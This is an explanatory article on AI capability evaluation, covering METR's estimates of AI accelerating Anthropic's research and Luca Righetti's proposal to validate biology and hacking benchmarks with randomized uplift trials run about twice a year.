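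Mowshowitz, unlike Anthropic, thinks the model should have triggered the threshold for AI research. Days before the release, METR had estimated that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. In September, Anthropic had said the threshold was not triggered because it did not observe a sustained doubling. METR's estimate is too uncertain to establish or rule out a doubling. Anthropic had added safeguards for Opus 4's biology risk because it could not rule the danger out. By that standard, METR's estimate would count in favor of triggering the threshold.

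The tests of Mythos 5.2 itself were less alarming. METR (2026) found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR based these conclusions on access to the model and on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It wrote its observations in September, before it finished the wider study of Anthropic's research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

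### Trials twice a year

Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial with novices, proposes instead in an essay for METR that developers keep running benchmarks on every model. Researchers would separately run randomized trials about twice a year to check what the benchmark scores mean.

Cost is a smaller obstacle to laboratory trials than it may seem. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, while Righetti estimates that VCT cost about $0.4 million to build and LAB-Bench, the broader set of biology questions, $2.9 million. Benchmarks are cheap to reuse, but one built mainly to show that models do worse than experts loses most of its value once models overtake the experts, often within months. Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than cost, since four people spent more than a year on the trial. AI companies could pool the money for trials, or government institutes could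 run them.

The $1.9 million comes to about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial large enough to detect a doubling in the odds of success, which would need roughly 600 people, would cost about $7.5 million. The actual cost would probably be lower because, according to Righetti, most of the expenses are fixed. He adds that giving participants another AI model is straightforward. That is true if the aim is to measure AI's help in general, but to compare one model with another, researchers would need a separate group for each.

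The main objection is that trials lag behind releases. Developers launched four new leading models while the laboratory trial was under way, and RAND's hacking trial was out of date before RAND published it. If a trial started every six months and took four months to produce a result, the latest result would always describe AI that was between four and ten months old.

Righetti argues that developers don't need to clear each release with a trial. If a later trial shows that a model helps novices more than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards, provided people use the model through its servers. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He accepts that the plan fails when a developer can't withdraw a release, when the possible harm in those months is too great, or when the next trial is too far away. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight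 model, so its developer can do little after a late warning.

Even a late result from testing a closed model could provide advance warning about open-weight models. On AISI's hacking tests, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed models by an estimated four to seven months. If the gap in biology is similar, a four-month trial of a closed model could finish shortly before developers release an open-weight model with similar abilities, but a ten-month trial would finish too late.

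Using trials to validate benchmarks is harder than the proposal suggests. Two trials a year allow only two comparisons of benchmark scores with uplift, and each is uncertain. By the time there are enough comparisons to fit a curve, models may have saturated the benchmark. Agents could also change what the benchmark has to predict, as they did in hacking. A single trial can still correct a large error, as the laboratory trial did when it showed that virologists had greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed without AI. Later trials of newer models can reuse its baseline.

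Righetti also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because the classifiers that block dangerous requests can take months to develop. Using the classifiers early lets a developer find the harmless scientific questions that they wrongly block. If a trial result then comes late, the developer only has to tighten a system that already works.
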